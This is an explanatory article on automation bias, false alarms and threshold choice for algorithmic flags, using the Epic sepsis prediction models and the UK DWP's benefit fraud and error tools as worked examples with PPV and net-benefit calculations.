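# Automation bias, false alarms and deciding when to slow the rollout of high-stakes AI

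## How flags, human review and pressure fit together

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, but the problem occurs wherever software sorts cases and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use software to identify patients who may be deteriorating, and benefit agencies use it to identify claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken. The software makes errors, so a member of staff usually reviews the case before anything serious happens to the patient or claimant. How well this safeguard works depends partly on the software and partly on the reviewer's working conditions.

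A system's *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, rather than the one that built it. For example, a hospital that buys a sepsis model from a software company is the deployer. The deployer may have little control over how the model works, but it chooses how high a score must be to alert staff and what staff must then do.

### A sepsis alert on a ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, the sooner the better. A nurse with a full ward can easily miss the early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, which have many other causes.

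Suppose a woman comes into hospital with a chest infection. Nurses enter her temperature, pulse and blood pressure in the electronic record, and the laboratory adds her blood results. Software then uses these data to score her risk of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of one such system, the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learning product from the American records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 features of the record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

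A *flag*, which hospitals call an alert, marks a case that may need action. Each health system sets a *threshold*, the score above which the software raises a flag. (Epic recommended 25 for an initial evaluation.) Some alerts don't use a learned model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a rule-based alert that fires when at least three of five readings, among them temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, meet preset limits.

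An alert can be a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before doing anything else, a number on a dashboard, a place on a worklist or a page to a rapid response team. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that pop-ups were the most common form in real use. *Alert to Action* reports that Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, sorted patients into four risk categories and interrupted staff only for the top two. It also describes a checklist with a timer that staff could see in the record.

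The next step is *human review*, in which a person examines a flagged case before or after the system's output takes effect. In the Qatari hospital workflow, the alert goes to the assigned nurse, who tells the physician. The physician reviews the record and either rules out sepsis on a form or confirms the suspicion and orders any treatment needed. If the woman with the chest infection has sepsis, the treatment may save her life, but otherwise she gets strong antibiotics she doesn't need. An *adverse action* is a step that hurts the person if the flag is wrong, such as giving an unneeded drug. An adverse action taken on a false alarm is a *wrongful action*.

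The last stage, appeal, hardly exists on a ward. A patient can complain or ask for a second opinion, but she may never learn that an alert played a part in her care. Correction mostly falls to clinicians, who stop the antibiotics when the tests come back negative.

### A fraud flag on a benefit claim

A man in Britain who has lost his job might claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The first payment can take up to six weeks, so he might ask for an advance, a loan that the state recovers from his later payments. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a machine-learning model on requests like his. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which pieced it together from 51 freedom-of-information requests.

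The department's own staff built this Advances Model, so the department is both builder and deployer. They trained it on past claims for advances, and it gives each new application a risk score. A high score sends the application to a caseworker, who either approves it for payment or asks the claimant for more information. The department insists that the flag marks a high risk of "incorrectness" and does not start a fraud investigation, and that no claimant loses benefit automatically. Both points matter, but a request for more information presumably leaves the man without his money until he answers it, and he asked for the advance because he could not wait.

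The DWP also uses *data matching*, which needs no learned model. It compares what a claimant declared with other bodies' records, such as property ownership at the Land Registry or earnings at the tax authority, and flags mismatches. A mismatch can come from fraud, a claimant's honest mistake or an official's error. The department's Risk Review Team applies data matching to claims already being paid, asks claimants for evidence, and passes the cases that still look wrong to specialist investigators. In January 2022 a member of parliament described constituents whose benefits the department had suspended before the team had completed its human review of their claims.

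A claimant has a more formal route of appeal than a patient. In Britain someone who disputes a benefit decision generally asks the department to reconsider and can then go to an independent tribunal. But an appeal needs a decision to contest, and a claim that is waiting for documents may not have one yet. Appealing is also easier when the claimant knows what went wrong. The DWP fully answered only seven of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied, and it most often justified its refusals by the risk that fraudsters would use the information to game the system. That risk is real, but withholding the information means that someone with a sound claim may have to prove their innocence without knowing what they are suspected of.

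With the Advances Model, the department also sends caseworkers a random selection of applications that did not score as high risk, mixed in with the others and without saying which are which. This is a form of *audit sample*, a set of cases that the deployer draws at random and has someone carefully re-examine to measure error rates. Without such a sample, nobody checks the unflagged cases, so nobody finds out how many bad ones are among them. Hiding the flags from caseworkers also helps, because they might otherwise treat a flag as evidence.

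### How often the flags are right

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the condition or error a system looks for. *Sensitivity* is the share of those cases that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of the remaining cases that it leaves unflagged. A *false alarm* is a flag on a case without the condition or error. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flags that are correct.

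At three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalisations. With the threshold at 25, the model flagged 62% of those (its sensitivity) and did not flag 87.6% of the others (its specificity). Only 14.5% of its flags were correct (its PPV), because patients without sepsis greatly outnumber patients with it. The nurse who answers the alerts experiences this last figure as about six false flags in every seven.

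No comparable figures are public for the British fraud tools that preceded the Advances Model. Requesters asked for accuracy and error rates between 2018 and 2022, but the department declined to release them.

### Following the flag, trusting the silence, ignoring both

A false alarm leads to wrongful action only if a person or an automatic step lets it through. Psychologists began to study the human part in this when airlines were automating more of the cockpit. The industry had blamed many accidents on human error and hoped that automation would remove it. Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that automation would produce new kinds of error. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), they and their colleagues defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut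 instead of watchfully searching for information. They had nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis in mind as well as aircraft.

Automation bias takes two forms, and Skitka's *Automation* gives the definitions that researchers still use. A *commission error* happens when a person follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. For example, a physician orders antibiotics because of a sepsis alert, although the chart in front of her suggests another diagnosis. An *omission error* happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. For example, a patient's score stays low and no alert appears, so a nurse who would once have worried about the patient's grey colour and quick breathing moves on to the next bed.

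People also miss things without automation, so automation is responsible for omissions only to the extent that the same people would have missed less without it. Skitka distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. The person may never look at the other information, or may look at it and give it less weight than the machine's output. Putting the contrary evidence on the same screen should help if the person never looked at it, but may do very little if they saw it and gave it less weight.

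The opposite failure is *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to flags, or stop responding, because most of them prove false or useless. A nurse who has answered a dozen such alerts in a morning may close the next one unread and miss a patient with sepsis.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley put excessive trust in automation and neglect of it into one scheme. *Use* is their neutral word for switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and so includes automation bias. *Disuse* is neglect of the automation. They traced it commonly to false alarms, which arise when designers balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is. Their fourth term, *abuse*, places the blame on designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the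 operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, a hospital might install an alert but give nobody the time to answer it properly.

These ideas were prompted by older technology but are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large panel of experts, describes the same pair of errors and finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

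The same nurse can close alerts unread all morning and still be reassured by a screen with no alert on it, so it would be a mistake to divide staff into the trusting and the sceptical. Reducing one failure also affects the other. If the hospital raises the alert threshold to spare staff false alarms, more true cases go unflagged, and catching them depends on whether anyone still checks the patients who have no flag.

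### Where the pressure comes from

Every flag adds a case to a reviewer's queue, and a longer queue leaves less time for each case. Savings targets also work against careful review. Currie and Spring describe a department that hoped data analytics would recoup billions of pounds lost to fraud, and an agency with such hopes has an incentive to count a stopped payment as a success before anyone has checked it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a promising way to relieve staff shortages in health care, so the tool may well be introduced where people have the least time to question it. Penalties for delay, whether in money or in reputation, favour treating first. American hospitals report their record on SEP-1, a federal measure of timely sepsis care, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*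 presents AI alerts as a way to improve that record.

All this leaves reviewers little room to check flags. They can clear a flag quickly by accepting or dismissing it, and the choice probably depends on which mistake would be worse for them. A doctor who fears a late sepsis diagnosis will lean towards accepting. A caseworker who must pay claims by a deadline may dismiss flags, while a colleague with a savings target accepts them and asks for more documents. So pressure alone does not predict which mistake a reviewer will make, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on time pressure and reliance on automation has given mixed results.

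### Why haste and delay can both hurt people

Checking every alert before acting on it delays treatment, which is especially dangerous in sepsis. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites a rise in mortality of about 8% for each hour that treatment starts late. This is a reason to act on alerts at once and to design them, as hospitals tend to, to favor sensitivity over specificity. But the figure applies to patients who have sepsis, and most flagged patients do not. For them, another half hour of thought does little harm and may spare them a drug that can cause allergic reactions or kidney damage. The clinician has to choose between treating at once and checking first without knowing whether the patient has sepsis.

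Benefit claims pose the same difficulty, but the errors affect different people. Stopping a payment too quickly can take rent money from someone entitled to it, while paying too quickly may send money to an organised gang, which was a serious problem for Universal Credit during the pandemic. A slow, careful check leaves an honest claimant without money until it ends. On the ward, one patient bears most of the risk from both errors. In fraud detection, the claimant bears the harm from a wrongful action while most of the gain goes to public funds, so a deployer can more easily overlook the harm.

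Whether delaying the rollout of a system protects people depends on what they get in the meantime. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second Epic model by August 2025, before anyone had published an independent test of it across several health systems. But the four health systems in the study had been running the first version, and the second did better at all of them on every measure. A hospital that kept the first version while testing the second for another year would have left its patients with the worse model.

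A deployer can prepare for this choice with a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for reducing or halting use. The timing is important because once a system is running, the people who decide whether to pause it work under the same queues and targets as the people who review its flags.

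## Estimating how many flags will be false

A deployer can estimate how many flags will be false before staff see any. The estimate requires the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, which is the easiest of the three to forget.

### The arithmetic of a rare condition

Imagine a benefit agency with 100,000 claims, 2% of which are wrong. It installs a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of the 2,000 wrong claims, the system flags 1,600 and misses 400. Of the 98,000 sound claims, it flags 10%, or 9,800. Reviewers therefore receive 11,400 flags, of which 1,600 are correct, so the PPV is 14%. For every wrong claim they find, they examine about six sound ones.

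With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *c* for the specificity, the general formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b \, s}{b \, s + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true flags, and the denominator adds the share that are false flags. When the condition is rare, the share of cases without it (1 − *b*) is close to 1, so the error rate on those cases applies to nearly everybody.

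Overall accuracy doesn't show how many flags are false. The imaginary system handles 89.8% of claims correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would get 98% right.

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 80% and the specificity at 90% and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 claims | False flags per 100,000 claims | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 9,950 | 4% |
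| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |

A wrong claim has an 80% chance of being flagged and a sound claim has a 10% chance, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by eight. Odds of 2 to 98 become 16 to 98. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate exceeds one in nine. An agency that tries the system on a batch of suspicious claims, 10% of them wrong, will see a PPV of 47% and may be dismayed by how far it falls when the system screens everyone else.

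Improving a system's specificity usually raises its PPV more than improving its sensitivity does. If the imaginary system caught every wrong claim, its PPV would rise only to 17%. If it still caught 80% but had a specificity of 99%, its PPV would be 62%. A deployer usually increases specificity by raising the threshold for flagging, which also makes the system miss more cases.

### What the Michigan counts add up to

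The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They counted a hospitalisation as flagged if the score reached 6 out of 100. Of the 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of these and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so 6,128 flags, or about 88%, were false.

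| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The PPV was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. The sensitivity was 33% and the specificity 83%, so a flag slightly less than doubled the odds of sepsis. That is why the PPV was lower than the imaginary agency's, even though the base rate, 6.6%, was more than three times as high.

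A PPV of 12% means that clinicians would evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (The journal originally printed 15, and *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected it.) Eight is the most favorable count, because it assumes that staff evaluate each patient only once and that a flag counts as correct if sepsis occurs at any later point in the stay. If they re-evaluated a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

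Even a correct flag may add nothing. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, while doctors had treated the other 660 promptly. So only about one in 38 of the 6,971 flags pointed to a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late. That share is a rough measure of what the alert could add, and it would be too low if some of the prompt treatment was a response to an alert. But it is much closer than the PPV to what a hospital wants to know before buying the alert.

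*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the same concern in 77,582 hospitalisations from the same hospital. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria.

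The researchers then computed the PPV in three ways. It was 16% when they counted every score up to discharge, 8% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 5% when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment. Since 4.9% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis anyway, a flag before treatment added almost no information. The last test is harsh, because doctors order a lactate test for patients who they only suspect might have sepsis, and a model has less information early in a stay. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 16% would have greatly overestimated the model's usefulness.

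### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's two main complaints, that the researchers had skipped the analysis and tuning that should come before real use, and that they had picked a low threshold, appropriate for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can.

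Epic's objection to the threshold is partly fair. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases that the model already missed. A threshold of 6 was not unusual, since Kamran and colleagues note that the hospital's operations committee chose it and that Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. When a later study used a threshold several points higher than most of Epic's customers did, the company told Becker's, another trade publication, that a lower one would give more timely alerts. Both of Epic's statements are true, and any choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed or late alerts.

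One of the Michigan results, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), did not depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of that gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those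 of the federal health agencies. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to a hospital or a patient. He seems to be right about that, since an alert could save a life only when clinicians have not yet recognised the sepsis.

### Flags that come too late

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first version of the model on all 145,885 adult visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Staff saw an alert in 7,183 of those visits. In 550 of these, the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours, a PPV of 7.6%. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time in the visit or the hospital stay that followed, 2,253 of the same alerts were right, and the PPV rose to 31.4%.

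The same alerts have a PPV of 8% or 31%, depending on what counts as a correct alert. The higher figure counts alerts as correct even if they came after the sepsis had begun, as half of the alerts on patients with sepsis did. The median warning time was zero minutes. Part of the delay may come from the hospitals' setup, which showed the alert only when someone opened the patient's chart, presumably often because they were already worried.

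The 7.6% may overstate how often the alert was right. The alert was live, so it could have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used to check the alerts.

An alert with a low PPV may still help patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes research in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their physicians received the alerts. Epic (2021) added that harmful interventions, such as overdoses of antibiotics or fluids, did not increase. If checking a flag takes a minute and the treatment is urgent, many false alarms may be acceptable. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss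 a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may have detected milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

### The newer model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic now cites this version when answering criticism. Researchers from Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models.

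Some evidence supports the reply. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues compared the old and new models with the threshold at each system set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The PPV was 7% to 14% for the old model and 13% to 26% for the new one. The new model also depends less on doctors having already spotted the problem. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate.

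Most flags were still false. A hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score people reliably in their first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

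Dutta and colleagues ran the new model, trained on local data, across nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in New England. They used *silent mode*, in which the software scored real patients as they came in but showed nothing to clinicians. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 21% reached the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against specificity. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours and a PPV of 11.4%.

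That figure is based on the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which is common in research and which the hospitals had used to train the model. The PPV was 6.8% under the definition behind SEP-1, the federal quality measure, and 5.9% under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

The PPV also depends on how predictions are counted. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues studied three Boston-area hospitals that used the model without local training, and found a PPV of 14.5% when each hospitalisation counted as one case. When they instead assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The 14.5% is the right figure for a hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watchlist once, but the 4% is closer to the experience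 of a nurse who sees alerts all night and is more relevant to alert fatigue.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that eight hours of silence greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same measure lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm on a patient who later develops sepsis silences the later, correct alert.

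### Why hospitals get different results

Among the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, those with more sepsis did not consistently have a higher PPV, though the formula might suggest they would. These are the results at 60% sensitivity, excluding early cases.

| Health system | Base rate | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
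| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth's base rate was less than half of Michigan's, but its PPV was higher because its specificity was higher. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's PPV would have been about 39%.

A model's specificity depends on who the patients without sepsis are. Michigan's hospital is a specialist centre, and many of its patients have cancer or several chronic diseases, which make their readings abnormal whether or not they have sepsis. Most patients in a general emergency department look nothing like a sepsis patient, so the model can easily avoid flagging them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the same pattern for the first version at nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. It performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple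 conditions were more common.

Specificity can vary within a single hospital system too. Among Tuttle and colleagues' patients under 34, 0.7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, the specificity was 99.2% and the PPV was 22.9%. Among those over 69, the base rate was ten times as high, but the specificity was 67.8% and the PPV was 13.7%. A deployer who combined the overall specificity with the older patients' base rate would expect a PPV of about 27%, roughly double the real one. The table for the imaginary agency is therefore safe to use only while the mix of sound cases stays the same.

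Sepsis is also harder to predict when it begins later, among people already ill with something else. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, often with an infection the patient had before arriving, but at the other two systems most began later. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it planned for.

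### Benefit claims

Outsiders know much less about benefit systems, and nearly always know only the PPV. *The Guardian* reported in June 2024, from official figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that about two thirds of the housing benefit claims a DWP system had flagged as high risk were legitimate. (Housing benefit helps people on low incomes with their rent.) A PPV of one third is higher than that of any sepsis model described above, but that doesn't mean the housing system did less harm. A false alarm on a ward may take up a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a household under review may have to prove it is entitled to the money it needs for rent.

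In the department's Targeted Case Reviews, officials re-examine Universal Credit claims already in payment. The share of reviews that find a payment error is the closest thing to a PPV for Universal Credit. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, puts it at 21%, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. At that rate, reviews find no payment error for about four in five people, and the researchers argue that many of them suffer needless stress. The department responds that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

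A fifth of the reviews could uncover enough overpayment to justify the programme's cost to the Treasury, even if the other four fifths were a burden on people who had done nothing wrong. To judge whether the department is choosing the right claims, one would also need to know how often reviews of randomly drawn claims find errors. If the random reviews found errors in 20% of claims, the department's selection would be adding almost nothing. If they found errors in 5%, it would be multiplying the yield by about four. The department is now trying out a machine-learning model to select claims for review, and a random audit sample would give it the comparison it needs. The 21% covers the reviews as a whole, so it can serve as a benchmark for the model but doesn't show how well the model performs.

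### What to compute before launch

The deployer should start by running the system in silent mode on its own cases. Once staff can see the flags, their behavior changes, which makes it hard to tell whether a doctor ordered antibiotics because the patient had sepsis or because of the flag. A hospital can score several months of patients in silent mode and look up who developed sepsis, preferably under more than one definition. A benefit agency has more work to do because nobody knows whether a claim is wrong until someone investigates it. Reviewers should carefully check some flagged claims and an audit sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.

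Estimating the PPV takes relatively little reviewing. If the imaginary agency reviewed 400 randomly chosen flags and found 14% of them right, it could be fairly confident that the true figure lay between about 11% and 18%. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. Only 400 of the 88,600 unflagged claims are missed cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include only four or five. If it included four, the total number missed could plausibly be anything from about 100 to 900, and the sensitivity anything from 64% to 94%. An agency that wants a better estimate has to review several thousand unflagged claims, and if it decides not to, it shouldn't claim to know how much fraud the system misses.

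With these results, the deployer can calculate the PPV per person and per flag, counting a flag as correct only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. It should calculate both at several thresholds, and separately for each site and for groups whose base rates or health differ, because an average across age groups hides these differences, as it did in Boston. It also needs the number of flags per day to work out how many reviewers it must find.

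The most useful figure is probably the share of flags that identify a real case that existing practice would have missed or handled late, the equivalent of Michigan's one in 38. A hospital can estimate this by comparing the time of each flag with the time of the first order for tests or treatment. A benefit agency can estimate how many of the wrong claims its ordinary checks would have caught anyway.

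These figures will eventually go out of date. When the pandemic began, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, as Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports. A deployer should record the mix of cases behind its estimates, so that it can tell when the mix has changed and estimate again.

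## Choosing the threshold and what a flag sets off

A deployer should choose the threshold and the response to a flag together. If an agency expects 14% of its flags to be right, that may be good enough when a flag only makes a caseworker take a second look, but much too low when it stops a family's benefit.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right. Acting on a true flag brings a benefit, *B*, and acting on a false alarm does harm, *C*, each compared with leaving the case alone. On average, acting brings a benefit of *pB* and does harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is larger when

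$$p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

If the benefit of acting on a correct flag is nine times the harm of acting on a false one, acting makes sense whenever the flag has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the benefit and harm are equal, it needs more than a 50% chance. Because only the ratio matters, a hospital has to say how many needless courses of antibiotics it would accept to treat one more patient with sepsis on time, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life.

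Deployers can easily overstate *B*. An alert about a patient who is already receiving antibiotics saves nobody, even though sepsis can kill, and stopping a wrong benefit claim saves only the future payments. Deployers can also understate *C*, because an agency sees its own staff costs more readily than a claimant's missed rent.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), used the same reasoning to score a whole system. Their measure, *net benefit*, counts each true flag as one and subtracts a fraction for each false flag. With *n* for the number of cases and *t* for the break-even probability, C/(C+B), it is

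$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true flags}}{n} - \frac{\text{false flags}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last fraction equals C/B, the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a case. A net benefit of 0.006 is as good as catching six cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms.

In the Michigan test of the first Epic model, 843 flags were right and 6,128 were false. Acting on every flag is therefore better than acting on none only if the benefit of catching a case outweighs the harm of about seven false alarms. Acting on every patient would also catch the 1,709 cases the model missed, but cause 29,775 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case. If the benefit of catching a case outweighs even that harm, the hospital would do better to ignore the model and act on every patient.

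| Value of catching one case | Net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations, acting on flags | Net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations, acting on everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −10 | −120 |
| 10 false alarms | 6 | −27 |
| 20 false alarms | 14 | 20 |

Acting on nobody always scores zero, so the model was the best guide only if a caught case was worth between about 7 and 17 actions. If "acting" means a two-minute bedside visit from a nurse, a caught case is surely worth more than 17 visits, and the hospital should visit everyone, as wards already do on their rounds. The model would be more useful for choosing whom to give a costlier test.

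Even this is generous to the alert, because it counts every case it flagged as a benefit. Doctors had treated 660 of the 843 patients promptly. If the alerts on those 660 did neither good nor harm, catching each of the other 183 would have to be worth about 33 false alarms.

### The marginal flag

A PPV is an average over all flags, from the near-certain to the barely suspicious, but moving the threshold adds or removes only the flags close to it. Suppose the imaginary agency with 100,000 claims considers catching one wrong claim worth nine false alarms, so that its break-even probability is 10%. It lowers the threshold and gets another 2,000 flags, of which only 60, or 3%, are right. The agency has accepted 1,940 more false alarms to catch 60 wrong claims, which it values at only 540 false alarms. The change would still look acceptable if the agency checked only the overall PPV, which falls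 from 14% to 12% and stays above 10%.

A deployer can choose the threshold by sorting its silent-mode results into bands by score, calculating the PPV in each band, and setting the threshold at the score where PPV falls to the break-even probability. This may show that the weakest flags it already acts on do more harm than good, even if the average PPV is well above break-even. When the review queue is full, the break-even probability rises, because time spent on a weak flag is taken from a stronger one.

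### What the flag sets off

The harm of a false alarm depends mostly on the response to it. Suppose that each of the imaginary agency's claims pays £100 a week and that checking one takes two weeks. The amounts in the next table are invented and include a rough allowance for worry and hardship.

| Response to a flag | Harm of a false alarm | Benefit of a true flag | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
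| Note to the caseworker | £5 | £50 | 9% |
| Request for evidence, payment continuing | £40 | £600 | 6% |
| Immediate suspension | £500 | £800 | 38% |

A note does little harm but also little good, because a busy caseworker may ignore it. A request for evidence takes up the claimant's time as well as the agency's, and stops most wrong payments after two weeks. Suspension stops them at once, but it can leave an entitled household borrowing to pay the rent. At a PPV of 14%, only the note and the request are worthwhile.

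The 38% figure makes suspension look better than it is, because it comes from comparing suspension with doing nothing, when the agency could ask for evidence instead. Compared with asking, suspension saves another £200 on each wrong claim and does another £460 of harm on each false alarm, so a flag would need a 70% chance of being right to justify suspension.

A hospital can compare a bedside visit, a blood test and immediate antibiotics in the same way. It can also set several thresholds on one score, much as Ochsner did when it interrupted staff only for patients in its top two risk categories.

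Asking first can still end in suspension. Some people with valid claims don't reply in time because they are ill, have moved or can't understand the letter. The harm of asking therefore depends on what the agency does when it gets no answer.

### Why the DWP stopped suspending first

The DWP's Risk Review Team used to stop people's Universal Credit while it checked their claims. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) quotes Kate Osamor, the MP who raised the matter in January 2022. She had heard from 29 constituents, one of whom had gone 11 months without payment. According to Currie and Spring, the department told Osamor that it had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221.

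It is unclear how many of the other 96% were fraudulent. Some people may still have been waiting for a decision, and others may never have managed to answer. But organised gangs had made many false claims during the pandemic and had little reason to send in evidence.

In January 2024, during a parliamentary committee's discussion of machine learning with the department, a member asked what happened to people's benefit during a check. Neil Couling, the official in charge of Universal Credit, replied that the department used to suspend all the cases but no longer did. According to the UK Parliament transcript, it changed because of feedback from claimants and elected representatives, and because it had cleared its pandemic backlog and could now check claims quickly. It would still suspend people who didn't respond.

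BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* linked this change to the department's AI tool. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) had shown payments pausing while a person reviewed a flagged claim. But Couling didn't name the Advances Model, and the suspensions Osamor described came from the Risk Review Team, which doesn't use it. The model scores requests for an advance before any money goes out, so the applicant waits and there is no payment to suspend. It is therefore unclear how much the change affected people the model had flagged.

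Less than two weeks after the hearing, a minister confirmed that under the new policy, payments would continue for claimants who sent all the evidence on time. But Maynard (2024), in *Social Security Benefits*, added that the department might suspend payments where there was a high risk of fraud or error. Since a flag is supposed to mark a high risk, this exception could cover many of the people the policy was meant to protect.

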